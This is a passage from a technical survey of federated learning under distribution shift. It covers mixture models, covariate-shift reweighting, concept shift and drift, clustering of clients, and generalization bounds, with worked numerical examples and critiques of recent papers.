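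The evidence for the mixture assumption is mixed. FedEM's largest gains over FedAvg on real images were on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, where the data were split so that clients have different labels. Those splits violate identical marginals, and a personalized model can gain on them just by learning each client's class proportions. On the two datasets with natural clients, the gains were 0.8 points and zero. The method gained 4.4 points on synthetic data that satisfy its assumptions, so it works when they hold, but there is little evidence from the natural datasets that real writers or characters differ in the way it assumes.

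### Mixtures without identical marginals

If the underlying distributions differ in $P(x)$, the mixture weights depend on the input, and a method must estimate each $p_m(x)$. FedGMM does this by fitting Gaussian mixtures to the clients' data jointly with the mixture weights. Hou, Shi and colleagues (2026) argue in *FedGMI* that Gaussian mixtures are too limited for high-dimensional data such as images. They instead use variational autoencoders (VAEs), which are networks that compress an input and reconstruct it. A trained VAE's loss on $x$ is approximately $-\log p(x)$ plus a constant, so a low loss indicates that the input is typical of that VAE's distribution.

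FedGMI trains one VAE and one classifier for each underlying distribution. A client assigns each example to a single distribution, based on the VAEs' losses and how many examples it has already assigned to each distribution, then trains that distribution's VAE and classifier on the example. With random starting points, clients tend to assign most examples to one VAE, so each client first trains its own VAE and the server picks $M$ that are far apart as the starting points.

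Hou and colleagues bound the share of wrong assignments by a quantity proportional to $M/\Delta^4$, where $\Delta$ is the smallest distance between the best parameters for two of the distributions. Halving that distance makes the bound 16 times as large. The proof assumes that the losses are strongly convex, which they aren't for neural networks, and that training starts close to the correct solution.

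They tested it with 50 clients, each with a random mix of upright images and images rotated by 90 degrees. On CIFAR-10 with five clients per round, FedGMI's two classifiers reached 67.9% and 68.2% on the rotation each specialized in, and about 57.5% on the other. FedSoft, an earlier method for mixtures, reached 56.1% and 56.8%. On the clients' own datasets, however, FedSoft scored 99.0% and FedGMI 82.7%. The clients seem to have trained on those datasets. If so, FedSoft overfitted badly, and comparing the methods on those datasets alone would have led to choosing the wrong one. FedGMI estimated each client's mix accurately on MNIST. On CIFAR-10 it ranked the clients correctly but understated the differences between them.

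Rotating an image of a cat doesn't change its label, so these experiments vary $P(x)$ and keep the labelling rule fixed. Because the VAEs learn only from inputs, the method could not distinguish two groups of users who receive the same newsletters but label them in opposite ways. FedEM separates such groups because it sorts examples by how well each classifier predicts their labels.

### The opposite assumption

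Covariate shift reverses the assumption, so clients share $P(y \mid x)$ and differ in $P(x)$. All the $p_k(x)$ are then equal, the floor is zero, and a single model can be best for every client if it is flexible enough. But a model with limited capacity or data is most accurate where training inputs are common, and those may not be the inputs it receives in use.

Ramezani-Kebrya, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Federated Learning under Covariate Shifts with Generalization Guarantees*, correct this by weighting the examples. They also let a client's own training and test inputs differ. If client $k$ multiplies its loss at $x$ by $P^{\text{test}}_l(x)/P^{\text{train}}_k(x)$, its expected weighted loss is

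$$\sum_{x,y} P^{\text{train}}_k(x)\,P(y \mid x)\,\frac{P^{\text{test}}_l(x)}{P^{\text{train}}_k(x)}\,\ell(w;x,y) = \sum_{x,y} P^{\text{test}}_l(x)\,P(y \mid x)\,\ell(w;x,y).$$

The right side is client $l$'s population risk. Summing the ratio over all $l$ makes every client train to reduce the whole federation's risk. The calculation requires all clients to share the same $P(y \mid x)$, so weighting can't correct for concept shift. It also requires every test input to have positive probability in training.

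Ramezani-Kebrya and colleagues prove that the learned model converges to one that minimizes the population risk as the data grow. With finite data, these weights can widen the generalization gap, as weighting by class can. If 90 of a client's 100 training examples have $x=1$ and the test inputs are split evenly between 0 and 1, the ten examples with $x=0$ get a weight of 5 each and the others 0.56, which reduces the effective sample size from 100 to 36. For ridge regression, a linear model with a penalty on large coefficients, they show that weighting lowers the excess risk in certain settings. They also report more than 16% higher accuracy than existing methods on CIFAR-10 with strongly imbalanced clients.

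Clients don't know the ratios and have to estimate them from unlabelled test inputs. In one version, the server shuffles all clients' test inputs and sends them out, which reveals the raw inputs but not which client each came from. In the other, clients share no data, and privacy and the amount of communication are the same as in FedAvg.

### Could clients check the assumption?

Clients can sometimes show with simple tests that their feature marginals differ. If their average image brightness differs by more than chance would explain, $P(x)$ differs. They could also train a classifier to guess which client an input came from. If it does better than chance on new inputs, the marginals aren't identical. Comparing class proportions alone isn't enough, because a difference may come from $P(x)$ or from $P(y \mid x)$.

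Confirming the assumption is much harder. In Dughmi and Pour's example, checking that $P(x)$ is uniform over $n$ possible inputs takes on the order of $\sqrt n$ examples. That is about 100 examples for 10,000 inputs, but about $2^{392}$ for the $2^{784}$ possible black-and-white images of 28 by 28 pixels. Dughmi and Pour also show that some marginals can't be told apart from others that require a different way of learning. In practice, clients can test only whether particular summaries of their inputs agree, and sharing these summaries reduces their privacy somewhat.

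Marfoq and colleagues suggest normalizing features separately at each client to make the assumption hold. This gives each feature the same mean and variance at every client, but the feature distributions can still differ. The assumption is safest when someone has designed the data collection to satisfy it, for example by giving radiologists at several hospitals the same set of scans to label.

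## Concept drift: disagreement between clients and change over time

When clients label the same input differently (concept shift), a client has to decide which other clients to share a model with. When the labelling rule changes over time (concept drift), it has to decide how much of its old data to keep. In both cases, extra data reduce noise, but data that follow a different labelling rule introduce bias.

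### When pooling helps a client

Suppose $K$ cinemas each collect $n$ audience ratings of the same film. Ratings at cinema $k$ have mean $\mu_k$ and variance $v$, and the means have variance $c$ across cinemas. Because the film is the same everywhere, the cinemas can differ only in how their audiences rate it, which is concept shift with identical feature marginals.

If a cinema averages its own ratings, its estimate of $\mu_k$ has an expected squared error of $v/n$. If it averages everyone's ratings, the error is $c(1-\frac1K) + \frac{v}{Kn}$, by the same cancellation as in the averaging example for the participation gap. Pooling is better when

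$$c\left(1-\tfrac1K\right) + \tfrac{v}{Kn} < \tfrac{v}{n}, \qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad c < \tfrac{v}{n}.$$

The number of clients cancels out, so adding clients doesn't make pooling worthwhile if $c$ is above the threshold. With $v = 1$ and $n = 100$, pooling helps only if $c$ is below 0.01, so the clients' means must have a standard deviation below 0.1, compared with 1 for individual ratings. Clients with little data have more to gain from pooling, since the threshold is 0.1 for a cinema with 10 ratings and 0.0001 for one with 10,000.

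A cinema can also mix the two averages. The best weight on its own average is $c/(c+v/n)$, and the rest goes to the pooled one. With 10 cinemas, $n = 100$ and $v = 1$, the squared errors are:

| Variance between cinemas, $c$ | Own ratings only | Everyone's ratings | Best mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.0100 | 0.0019 | 0.0018 |
| 0.01 | 0.0100 | 0.0100 | 0.0055 |
| 0.1 | 0.0100 | 0.0910 | 0.0092 |
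| 1 | 0.0100 | 0.9010 | 0.0099 |

Mixing matters mostly near the threshold. Elsewhere, the better of the two simple strategies does almost as well.

### The same threshold for other models

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Minimax Estimation for Personalized Federated Learning*, prove a version of this result for any smooth, strongly convex loss. Let $h^2$ bound the average squared distance between the clients' best parameters and their mean, so that $h^2$ plays the role of $c$. If clients have similar amounts of data, and ignoring constant factors, the excess risks are:

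- for any method, on the hardest problem with this much heterogeneity, at least $\min(\frac1n, h^2) + \frac{1}{Kn}$;
- for FedAvg, at most $h^2 + \frac{1}{Kn}$;
- for local training, at most $\frac1n$.

FedAvg matches the lower bound when $h^2$ is below $1/n$, and local training matches it when $h^2$ is above $1/n$. One of the two is therefore always minimax optimal, meaning that no method can improve on its worst-case guarantee by more than a constant factor. The proof of the lower bound uses a logistic regression problem in which all clients draw their inputs from the same distribution and differ only in their coefficients, so concept shift alone is enough to produce the bound.

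This result suggests training both ways and deploying whichever model has the lower test error. But Chen and colleagues warn against concluding that the two methods are enough in practice, because the constants matter. In the table, choosing between them at $c = 0.01$ gives nearly twice the error of the best mix, which is consistent with the theorem because it holds only up to constant factors. The analysis also assumes that both methods minimize their training loss exactly, so it leaves out client drift.

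FedProx lies between the two strategies. Each client trains its own model with a penalty of $\frac{\lambda}{2}$ times the squared distance to the global model, so $\lambda = 0$ gives local training and a very large $\lambda$ gives a single shared model. In the cinema example, FedProx computes exactly the mix described above, and the best penalty is $\lambda = 2v/(nc)$. Chen and colleagues conjectured, but could not prove, that FedProx is optimal for intermediate heterogeneity. *The Effect of Personalization in FedProx* (2024) largely confirms the conjecture by proving that FedProx, with a penalty adapted to the heterogeneity, achieves a nearly minimax-optimal rate and consistently outperforms local training.

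### Bounds that use label discrepancy

A similar comparison works for classifiers. Let $R_j$ be client $j$'s population risk and $R_{\text{mix}}$ the risk on the mixture of all clients. Define the discrepancy $\Delta_j$ as the largest difference $|R_j(g) - R_{\text{mix}}(g)|$ over all models $g$ in the class. Suppose also that every model's empirical risk is within $\varepsilon_j$ of its population risk on client $j$'s sample, and within $\varepsilon_{\text{mix}}$ on the pooled sample. The guarantees then follow in two steps:

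1. The model with the lowest empirical risk on a sample has a population risk at most $2\varepsilon$ above that of any other model. So local training costs client $j$ at most $2\varepsilon_j$ compared with its best model.
2. The pooled model is within $2\varepsilon_{\text{mix}}$ of client $j$'s best model on the mixture. Going from the mixture to client $j$ changes the risk of each of these two models by at most $\Delta_j$, so the pooled model costs client $j$ at most $2\varepsilon_{\text{mix}} + 2\Delta_j$.

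Pooling has the better guarantee when $\Delta_j < \varepsilon_j - \varepsilon_{\text{mix}}$. If the feature marginals are identical and the labels are 0 or 1, the discrepancy in error rates comes only from the labels. It is at most $\sum_x P(x)\,|p_j(x) - \bar p(x)|$, the average absolute difference between the client's label probabilities and the mixture's. For clients A and B in the previous section, this bound is 0.4. The rule "always 1" reaches it, since its error is 10% at A and 50% on the mixture.

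This condition is conservative because it compares two upper bounds. Even with unlimited data, the bound allows A to lose 80 percentage points of accuracy from pooling, but A loses only 30 with the best shared rule. A client may well benefit from pooling even when the condition fails.

Ziliaskopoulos and Vinel (2026), in *Decision-Focused Federated Learning Under Heterogeneous Objectives and Constraints*, apply this kind of comparison to clients that use predictions to choose the lowest-cost solution to an optimization problem. How much a small disagreement between clients changes their choices depends on the shape of the allowed region. If one client faces costs of $(1, 1+\epsilon)$ and another $(1+\epsilon, 1)$, and both choose from the same polygon, they can choose opposite corners however small $\epsilon$ is. If the region is a disc, their choices differ only by an amount proportional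 to $\epsilon$. In their experiments, including one on electricity prices, mixing the local and federated models according to validation results reduced both the total loss and the harm to the worst-off client.

### An experiment with growing concept shift

Fermanian, Le Bars and Bellet (2026), in *Adaptive Personalized Federated Learning via Multi-task Averaging of Kernel Mean Embeddings*, simulated 100 clients with 10 examples each and the same distribution of inputs. Each label is a linear function of the input plus noise, with coefficients that depend on the client. The clients form two groups, and a parameter $\sigma_c^2$ controls how much the coefficients vary within a group. When $\sigma_c^2$ is 0, clients in the same group share coefficients, and the other group has the opposite ones. When it is 1, all clients' coefficients are independent.

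Pooling within the correct group beat local training when $\sigma_c^2$ was below 0.5 and did worse above it. This is the pooling threshold again, and its value depends on the set-up, including the 10 examples per client. Knowing the true groups wasn't enough to decide whether to pool, because clients in the same group can still differ too much.

Their own method uses data to choose weights for the other clients. Each client sends one vector summarizing its joint distribution of inputs and labels, and the target client then looks for the weighted combination of vectors closest to its own distribution. For any set $V$ of clients that includes the target client, their bound on the squared distance has two main terms. One is the squared distance to the most different client in $V$, and the other is inversely proportional to the total number of examples in $V$. Adding a client to $V$ always lowers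 the second term but may raise the first. The bound holds for every $V$, including the best one, so the method comes close to the best trade-off without knowing the groups. In the experiment, the method gained from the other clients below the threshold and relied on them less above it.

The summary must give enough weight to the labels. If the inputs have many dimensions and the label is a single value, a difference in labels barely changes the summary, so clients that label the same inputs differently look alike.

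### Kinds of shift side by side

In *Client-Conditional Federated Learning via Local Training Data Statistics*, Brännvall (2026) tested several kinds of heterogeneity with the same training procedure. Clients belong to groups, and each client is tested on data from its own distribution. The table gives accuracy in percent for FedAvg, for the best of the other existing methods, and for an "oracle" that trains one model for each true group.

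| Kind of shift | Data and groups | FedAvg | Best other method | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label shift: groups hold different classes | CIFAR-10, 5 groups | 32.5 | 90.6 | 92.7 |
| Covariate shift: same task, different kinds of object | CIFAR-10, 3 groups | 94.3 | 97.2 | 97.9 |
| Covariate shift: rotated images | Fashion-MNIST, 4 groups | 78.9 | 86.8 | 90.0 |
| Concept shift: groups sort the same images into different categories | Fashion-MNIST | 67.1 | 94.3 | 95.0 |
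| Concept shift: each group shuffles the labels | CIFAR-10, 2 groups | 40.8 | 77.3 | 79.5 |
| Concept and covariate shift together | CIFAR-10, 6 groups | 74.3 | 88.0 | 91.4 |

The rows use different tasks, so their results can't be used to rank the kinds of shift by difficulty. The label-shift row looks the worst partly because a client with few classes has an easier test if its model knows which classes they are. In the extreme case, with ten groups of one class each, local training scored 100% and FedAvg 17.2%. A logit shift could recover some of the accuracy FedAvg loses.

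No such correction exists for shuffled labels. If two groups use independent random labellings of ten classes, they agree on a given class with probability 1/10. A shared model can match only one group's labels on the other classes, so its best possible accuracy is $0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.5 = 55\%$ on average over labellings. On the MNIST digits, FedAvg scored 49.5% with two groups, while local training scored 98.1%. Most of FedAvg's error there therefore comes from the floor described in the previous section, which better optimization could not remove.

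On CIFAR-10 with shuffled labels, local training scored 66.8%, well above FedAvg but 13 points below the oracle. Data from other clients helped, provided that those clients had the same labelling rule. Such data help more when clients have less of their own. In a label-shift test on CIFAR-10 with two groups, Brännvall reduced each client's data from 4,000 examples to 200 while keeping the total fixed. Local training's accuracy fell from 76.7% to 44.6%, while the oracle's fell only from 87.1% to 86.3%.

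The results in the table come from single runs, and the table leaves out Brännvall's own method, which gives one model summary statistics of the client's data as an extra input. This method matched the oracle in most tests and beat it by 1.5 to 2.9 points when concept and covariate shift occurred together. But he trained the model on pooled data, so its performance in federated training is still unknown.

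### Can these clients share a model?

Real clients don't have group labels, so a server has to infer the groups. *Clustered Federated Learning* (Sattler, Müller and Samek, 2019) calls clients congruent if one set of parameters minimizes every client's risk at once, at least locally. Clients are incongruent if their labelling rules conflict or if the model is too small to fit all the clients.

The test uses the clients' gradients after ordinary federated training has converged, when their weighted sum is close to zero. If each client's own gradient is also close to zero, the clients are congruent. If some individual gradients are large, the clients are incongruent, because their gradients would move the shared model in different directions. The two clients in the client-drift example are incongruent, with gradients of 0.9 and −0.9 at the joint optimum.

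The gradients also show how to split the clients. With two underlying distributions, the gradients of clients in the same group point the same way and those of clients in different groups point in opposite ways. Their cosine similarity, which measures the angle between two vectors, is 1 within a group and −1 across groups. The method then works as follows:

1. Train one model on all clients until it converges.
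2. If every client's gradient is small, stop and keep the shared model.
3. Otherwise, split the clients in two so that the highest similarity between clients on opposite sides is as low as possible.
4. Repeat the procedure within each half.

If a split makes performance worse, the clients can return to the shared model. In theory, the split is correct if sampling noise in each client's gradient is small compared with the gradient itself. In simulations with 100 parameters, the split was almost always correct even when the noise was larger than this and there were more than ten groups.

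The cutoff in step 2 is hard to choose. With finite data, clients with identical distributions still have nonzero gradients at the shared optimum. In the cinema example, the average squared gradient is proportional to $c + v/n$, so at the pooling threshold it is only twice as large as it would be from noise alone. A cutoff that is too low separates clients who would benefit from each other. Large networks can instead hide real differences between clients. If no two clients share an image, a network can memorize everyone's labels, and all training gradients vanish even though the labelling rules conflict. Gradients on held-out examples would reveal the conflict.

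Other clustering methods keep several models and let each client train the one with the lowest loss on that client's data. IFCA, one such method, can depend heavily on its starting point. In Brännvall's test with shuffled CIFAR-10 labels, it scored 41.1% with two groups and 71.7% with four, even though he gave it the true number of groups.

### Change over time

When a client's labelling rule changes, its training data and its old test data follow a rule that no longer applies. Write $R_t$ for the population risk at time $t$ and $\hat R_t$ for the empirical risk on data from that time. For a model $w$ that a client uses at time $t+1$,

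$$R_{t+1}(w) - \hat R_t(w) = \big[R_t(w) - \hat R_t(w)\big] + \big[R_{t+1}(w) - R_t(w)\big].$$

The first bracket is the ordinary generalization gap, and the second is the effect of drift. Only the first shrinks with more data. A held-out set from time $t$ estimates $R_t$, so we can use it to detect the generalization gap but not the effect of drift.

Suppose a spam filter has an error of 5% on last year's training messages and 10% on messages held out from last year. The user has since changed their mind about 20% of messages, regardless of whether the filter was right about them. The filter is now wrong on 10% of the unchanged messages and 90% of the changed ones, so its error is $0.8 \times 10\% + 0.2 \times 90\% = 26\%$. More held-out messages from last year would only make the estimate of 10% more precise.

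Scoring the model on each new batch of labelled data before training on it gives a better estimate. The labels are essential because, if only $P(y \mid x)$ changes, the distribution of inputs stays the same and no test that uses inputs alone can detect the drift.

### How much old data to keep

Suppose now that the mean rating of the film moves each month by a random step with variance $q$, and that a cinema collects $n$ new ratings every month. If it estimates the current mean by averaging the last $m$ months, the expected squared error is

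$$\frac{v}{mn} + q\,\frac{(m-1)(2m-1)}{6m}.$$

The first term is the variance from having limited data, and it falls as $m$ grows. The second is the cost of using outdated ratings, and it rises. With $v = 1$, $n = 100$ and $q = 0.001$, the errors, in thousandths, are:

| Months kept | One cinema | Ten cinemas with the same mean and the same drift |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 5.25 | 0.75 |
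| 5 | 3.20 | 1.40 |
| 10 | 3.85 | 2.95 |
| 20 | 6.68 | 6.23 |

One cinema training alone should keep five or six months of data, but ten cinemas training together should keep only two, because they already have enough recent data to average out most of the noise. So if clients drift together, a federation can discard old data sooner than a client that trains alone. A forecast for next month has an additional error of $q$, regardless of $m$.

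### A bound for a drifting federation

Peng, Zhang and Tang (2025), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis for Federated Learning under Concept Drift*, include drift in their definition of generalization error. They assume that all clients' data follow the same distribution at any given time, and that this distribution changes among $D$ possible ones as a Markov chain, so the probability of the next distribution depends only on the current one. The model trains on data from the current distribution, with weight $\alpha$, and the previous one, with weight $1-\alpha$. After deployment, it is used on data from the current distribution for a share $\tau_1$ of the time. Then the distribution changes, and the old model stays in use for the remaining share $\tau_2$ while the clients train a new one.

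The stationary generalization error is the expected gap between population and empirical risk, weighted by $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$ and averaged over the long-run behaviour of the chain. The bound on it combines four terms:

| Training data | Test data | Weight | Quantity in the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current | Current | $\tau_1\alpha$ | $I$ |
| Previous | Current | $\tau_1(1-\alpha)$ | $I + \mathrm{KL}(\text{previous} \,\Vert\, \text{current})$ |
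| Current | Next | $\tau_2\alpha$ | $I + \mathrm{KL}(\text{current} \,\Vert\, \text{next})$ |
| Previous | Next | $\tau_2(1-\alpha)$ | $I + \mathrm{KL}(\text{previous} \,\Vert\, \text{next})$ |

Here $I$ is the mutual information between the trained model and one training example, which measures how much the model depends on that example. Each quantity enters the bound through a concave function, which is a square root if very large losses are about as rare as under a normal distribution. As the clients collect more data, $I$ goes to zero but the KL terms remain. In that limit, a larger $\alpha$, which puts less weight on old data, always improves the bound. This agrees with the cinema example, where old data help only while the current data are noisy.

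The bound also divides every term by the number of clients $K$, which can't be right for the drift terms. Suppose the loss is $(w-x)^2$, the data are zeros and ones, and their average moves from 0.1 to 0.9 at every client. A model at $w = 0.1$ then has an extra loss of 0.64 whether there are ten clients or ten thousand, but the bound shrinks toward zero as $K$ grows. More clients can reduce training noise, but not the effect of a change that happens to all of them. The paper's conclusion that adding clients protects against drift is therefore unreliable, though comparisons between patterns of drift at a fixed $K$ don't depend on this factor.

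Concept drift can follow a periodic, gradual or random pattern. In the periodic pattern, the distribution stays the same with probability $p$ and otherwise moves to the next one in a cycle. In the gradual pattern, it always moves to one of its two neighbours. In the random pattern, it can jump to any other distribution. If the distributions are evenly spaced Gaussians, the KL divergence grows with the square of the distance, so long jumps raise the bound most. When $p$ is small, so that the distribution changes often, the bound is highest for random drift, lower for periodic drift and lowest for gradual drift.

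Peng, Zhang and Tang tested this with FedAvg on a federation of Raspberry Pi computers, using rotated MNIST digits and a synthetic task in which a circular class boundary moves. They ran the CIFAR-10 experiments on a server. When changes were frequent, random drift gave higher test error than periodic drift, as predicted. When changes were rare, the order reversed. Gradual drift did not always have its predicted advantage over periodic drift. They suggest this was because the real distances between distributions were asymmetric, unlike those in the Gaussian model.

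Only the moving circle is concept drift in the strict sense, a change in the labelling rule. Rotating an image of a seven does not change its label, and the CIFAR-10 experiment changed the class proportions. The KL divergence in the bound compares joint distributions, so the theory covers all of these changes, but the experiments provide little evidence about drift in the labelling rule.

The training method adds a penalty that pushes the network to represent current and previous data with similar distributions. On images whose rotation changed every 100 rounds, it beat plain retraining in all six tests, for example by 67.2% to 55.3% on Fashion-MNIST with random drift and by 72.6% to 66.9% on CIFAR-10 with periodic drift. Two earlier methods that raise the learning rate after drift did worse than plain retraining in ten of twelve comparisons. The new method is also meant to reduce mutual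 information by adding random noise to the loss. As written, though, the noise doesn't depend on the parameters, so it leaves the gradient unchanged, and the improvement probably comes from the penalty.

### Drift that reaches clients at different times

Clients often drift at different times. A new kind of scam may reach users in one country months before it reaches users in another, and during those months drift produces concept shift between clients. Suppose the means of a share $s$ of the clients have moved by $\delta$ and the rest haven't changed. The variance between clients is then $s(1-s)\delta^2$, which starts at zero, peaks at $\delta^2/4$ when half of the clients have changed, and returns to zero when all have. With $v = 1$, $n = 100$ and $\delta = 1$, this variance is above the pooling threshold of 0.01 from when about 1% of the clients have changed until about 99% have. A single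 global model is the right choice before and after the transition, but not during it. A single rule for discarding old data doesn't work during the transition either, because clients that have changed should discard their old data while the others should keep theirs.

In *Federated Learning under Distributed Concept Drift*, Jothimurugesan, Hsieh and colleagues (2023) treated concept drift as a clustering problem. Their method, FedDrift, maintains several models and assigns clients to them as the data change, so clients that have already drifted can train together. Peng, Zhang and Tang point out that the method takes a lot of computation, because clients must evaluate their data on several models at every step.

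*Classifier Clustering and Feature Alignment for Federated Learning under Distributed Concept Drift* (Chen, Xue and colleagues, 2024) introduces FedCCFA, which clusters only the classifiers (the last part of the network), separately for each class. Two clients who disagree about what counts as spam may still need the same features to read a message, so they can share most of the network and keep different classifiers for the classes they disagree about.

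A client can also store its own labels outside the network. In *Personalized Federated Learning through Local Memorization*, Marfoq, Neglia and colleagues (2022) train a global model once, and each client stores the model's representations of its examples along with their labels. For a new input, the client finds the stored examples with the most similar representations and mixes their labels with the global model's prediction, using a weight chosen on validation data. After drift, the client can adapt by replacing its stored examples, without retraining the global model, as long as the old representation still separates inputs that have different labels under the new rule.

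FEROMA, the method in *Federated Learning with Profile Mapping under Distribution Shifts and Drifts* (Li, Fenoglio and colleagues, 2026), matches data distributions instead of clients. Each client summarizes its current data in a short vector, with added noise for privacy, and the server compares this vector with those from the previous round. The client then receives an average of the models that trained on the most similar data. If a client's data come to resemble another client's data from the previous round, it receives that client's model instead of adapting its own.

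They tested four kinds of shift at three levels of severity, with drift every four rounds, every two rounds or every round. Accuracy in percent, averaged over all these conditions, was:

| Method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CheXpert (chest X-rays) | Office-Home (photos of objects) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 71.8 | 33.0 | 59.1 | 41.0 |
| Sattler and colleagues' clustering | 76.6 | 33.9 | 62.3 | 34.8 |
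| FedDrift | 57.0 | 29.2 | 72.3 | 42.1 |
| FEROMA | 90.7 | 44.2 | 72.4 | 42.4 |

FEROMA led by a wide margin on the simulated shifts, but FedDrift was within 0.3 points of it on the two datasets with natural differences. FedDrift did worse than FedAvg on the simulated shifts and needed too much computation to run with 50 or 100 clients. The averages combine all kinds of shift, so they don't show how well any method handles concept drift alone.

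More frequent drift didn't hurt FedAvg. In the most severe setting on MNIST, its accuracy was 63.5% with 5 changes in 20 rounds and 68.6% with 20 changes. This may be because clients whose data change every round train the shared model on a broader mix of data.

Like FedGMI, FEROMA can't distinguish between conflicting labelling rules using inputs alone, but Li and colleagues report that a small labelled validation set substantially improves accuracy in this case.

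## Bounds from the richness of the model class and the distance between distributions

The pooling rules in the previous section assume that every model's empirical risk lies within some $\varepsilon$ of its population risk. The classical justification is uniform convergence, which bounds the generalization gap for all models in a class at once.

### One bound for every model

Suppose somebody fixes a model before any data arrive, and its loss always lies between 0 and 1. Hoeffding's inequality then guarantees, with probability at least $1-\delta$, that

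$$R(w) - \hat R(w) \le \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

With 10,000 examples and $\delta = 5\%$, the right side is 0.012. This guarantee doesn't apply to a trained model, because the model depends on the sample. Uniform convergence therefore gives a bound that holds simultaneously for every model that training could have picked. If the class has $N$ models, each one gets a failure probability of $\delta/N$, so $\ln(1/\delta)$ becomes $\ln(N/\delta)$. For a million models, the right side rises only to 0.029.

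Most classes contain infinitely many models, so $\ln N$ needs a substitute. There are two common ones:

- The VC dimension $d$, familiar from the section on identical feature marginals, limits how many different labellings a class can produce. On $n \ge d$ inputs the limit is $(en/d)^d$, so $d \ln(en/d)$ replaces $\ln N$. Linear classifiers with nine features and an intercept have $d = 10$.
- The Rademacher complexity measures how well the class can fit noise. Give each training example a random sign, $+1$ or $-1$, find the model whose losses line up best with the signs, and average the result over all signs. A single model scores zero. If the loss is 0 or 1 and the class can produce any pattern of mistakes, the score is 1/2.

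The bound on the gap contains twice the Rademacher complexity, so a complexity of 1/2 allows a gap of 1, which makes the bound uninformative. Large neural networks can often memorize arbitrary labels, so this kind of bound is usually uninformative for them unless it restricts the class further.

### Weights and the effective sample size

In a federation, client $k$ has weight $\lambda_k$ and $n_k$ examples. Replacing one of its examples changes the weighted empirical risk by at most $\lambda_k/n_k$. The chance part of the bound depends on the sum of the squares of these changes, and client $k$ contributes $n_k(\lambda_k/n_k)^2 = \lambda_k^2/n_k$. Mohri and colleagues use this to prove that, for fixed weights and with probability at least $1-\delta$, every model in the class satisfies

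$$R(w) \le \hat R(w) + 2\,\mathfrak{R}(\lambda) + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2\,n_{\text{eff}}}}, \qquad n_{\text{eff}} = \left(\sum_k \frac{\lambda_k^2}{n_k}\right)^{-1}.$$

Here $\mathfrak{R}(\lambda)$ is the Rademacher complexity with client $k$'s examples weighted by $\lambda_k/n_k$. The effective sample size $n_{\text{eff}}$ equals the total $n$ when every example has equal weight, and any other weighting lowers it. For the 0-1 loss, the complexity term $2\mathfrak{R}(\lambda)$ is at most $\sqrt{2d\ln(en/d)/n_{\text{eff}}}$, where $n$ is the number of examples with positive weight.

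Suppose one hospital has 9,100 patients, nine others have 100 each, and the class has $d = 10$. With $\delta = 5\%$, the bound on the gap is:

| Weights | $n_{\text{eff}}$ | Complexity term | Chance term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By number of patients | 10,000 | 0.126 | 0.012 | 0.138 |
| Equal for all ten hospitals | 1,110 | 0.378 | 0.037 | 0.414 |
| All on one small hospital | 100 | 0.813 | 0.122 | 0.935 |

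Weighting the hospitals equally cuts the effective sample size by nearly nine tenths, because 900 patients carry 90% of the weight. All three totals are also pessimistic, because they hold for any data distribution and even for models that no sensible training run would return.

Wei, Li and colleagues reduce this pessimism in *Non-IID Federated Learning with Sharper Risk Bound* by measuring complexity only among models whose losses are close to those of the best one. For shallow models with low-rank weight matrices, their bound on the excess risk shrinks as $K/n$, where $K$ is the number of clients. This improves on the usual $1/\sqrt n$ only if each client has many examples. With 10,000 examples across 10 clients, $K/n$ is 0.001 and $1/\sqrt n$ is 0.01, but with 1,000 clients $K/n$ is 0.1. If every client has the same number of examples, $K/n$ is one over that number, so adding more such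 clients doesn't improve the bound.

### When the target differs from the training mixture

So far the model serves the same mixture that produced its training data. Let $P$ be that mixture and $T$ the target distribution. For a loss between 0 and 1,

$$R_T(w) - R_P(w) = \sum_z \big(T(z) - P(z)\big)\,\ell(w;z) \;\le \sum_{z:\,T(z)>P(z)} \big(T(z)-P(z)\big) = \mathrm{TV}(T,P).$$

The inequality comes from setting the loss to 1 wherever the target gives an example more probability than the training mixture does, and to 0 elsewhere. Adding the total variation distance to a uniform-convergence bound therefore gives a bound for the target. Mohri and colleagues prove a version that uses the distance from the target to the nearest mixture of the clients. They measure this distance as the summed absolute difference, which is twice the total variation distance and so twice as large as necessary.

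Under label skew, all distributions share $P(x \mid y)$, and the distance simplifies to

$$\mathrm{TV}(T,P) = \tfrac12\sum_{x,y} P(x\mid y)\,\big|T(y)-P(y)\big| = \tfrac12 \sum_y \big|T(y)-P(y)\big|.$$

In the label-skew example, the pooled data are 50% class 1 and client A's data are 90% class 1, so the distance between them is $\tfrac12(0.4+0.4) = 0.4$. The classifier that predicts $y = x$ errs 20% of the time on both, but the bound allows an error of up to 60% on client A's data.

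The exact change in risk is $0.4\,(r_1 - r_0)$, where $r_1$ and $r_0$ are the error rates on the two classes. It reaches 0.4 only if the classifier gets every class-1 example wrong and every class-0 example right, as the rule "always 0" does. If the error rates are 25% on class 1 and 15% on class 0, the risk rises by 4 percentage points. The distance term is loose because it depends only on the two distributions, so it adds 0.4 even for a good classifier. Replacing the total variation distance with the largest change in risk over the class would still give 0.4 if the class contains "always 0".

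Multiplying the training risk by the largest ratio of target to training class frequency gives a tighter bound. No class is more than 1.8 times as common in the target as in training, so $R_T(w) \le 1.8\,R_P(w)$. The bound is 36% for the classifier with 20% error and 9% for one with 5% error. But the ratio is infinite if the target contains a class that is missing from the training mixture.

Differences in the inputs can make the distance term even looser. If every hospital prints its name in the corner of its scans, the total variation distance between any two hospitals' distributions is 1, even if the model ignores the corner. When clients disagree about labels, though, the distance term can be accurate, as it was for the rule "always 1" in the section on feature marginals.

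### Agnostic federated learning

If nobody knows the target mixture, one option is to prepare for all of them. In agnostic federated learning, Mohri and colleagues choose a set $\Lambda$ of possible client weights and minimize the risk under the worst of them:

$$\min_w \max_{\lambda\in\Lambda} \sum_k \lambda_k R_k(w).$$

Since the sum is linear in $\lambda$, its maximum over all mixtures occurs when a single client has all the weight. Minimizing the worst-case risk over mixtures therefore means minimizing the highest risk of any client. Training works like a two-player game on the empirical risks, in which one step changes the model to lower the weighted loss and another raises it by shifting weight toward clients with high losses. Mohri and colleagues prove that this procedure converges for convex losses.

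They also give an example where ordinary training does worse by a constant amount, even with unlimited data. There is one possible input, which client 1 always labels 1 and client 2 labels 1 half of the time. The model trained on the equal mixture gives label 1 probability 75%, and the agnostic model gives it probability 50%.

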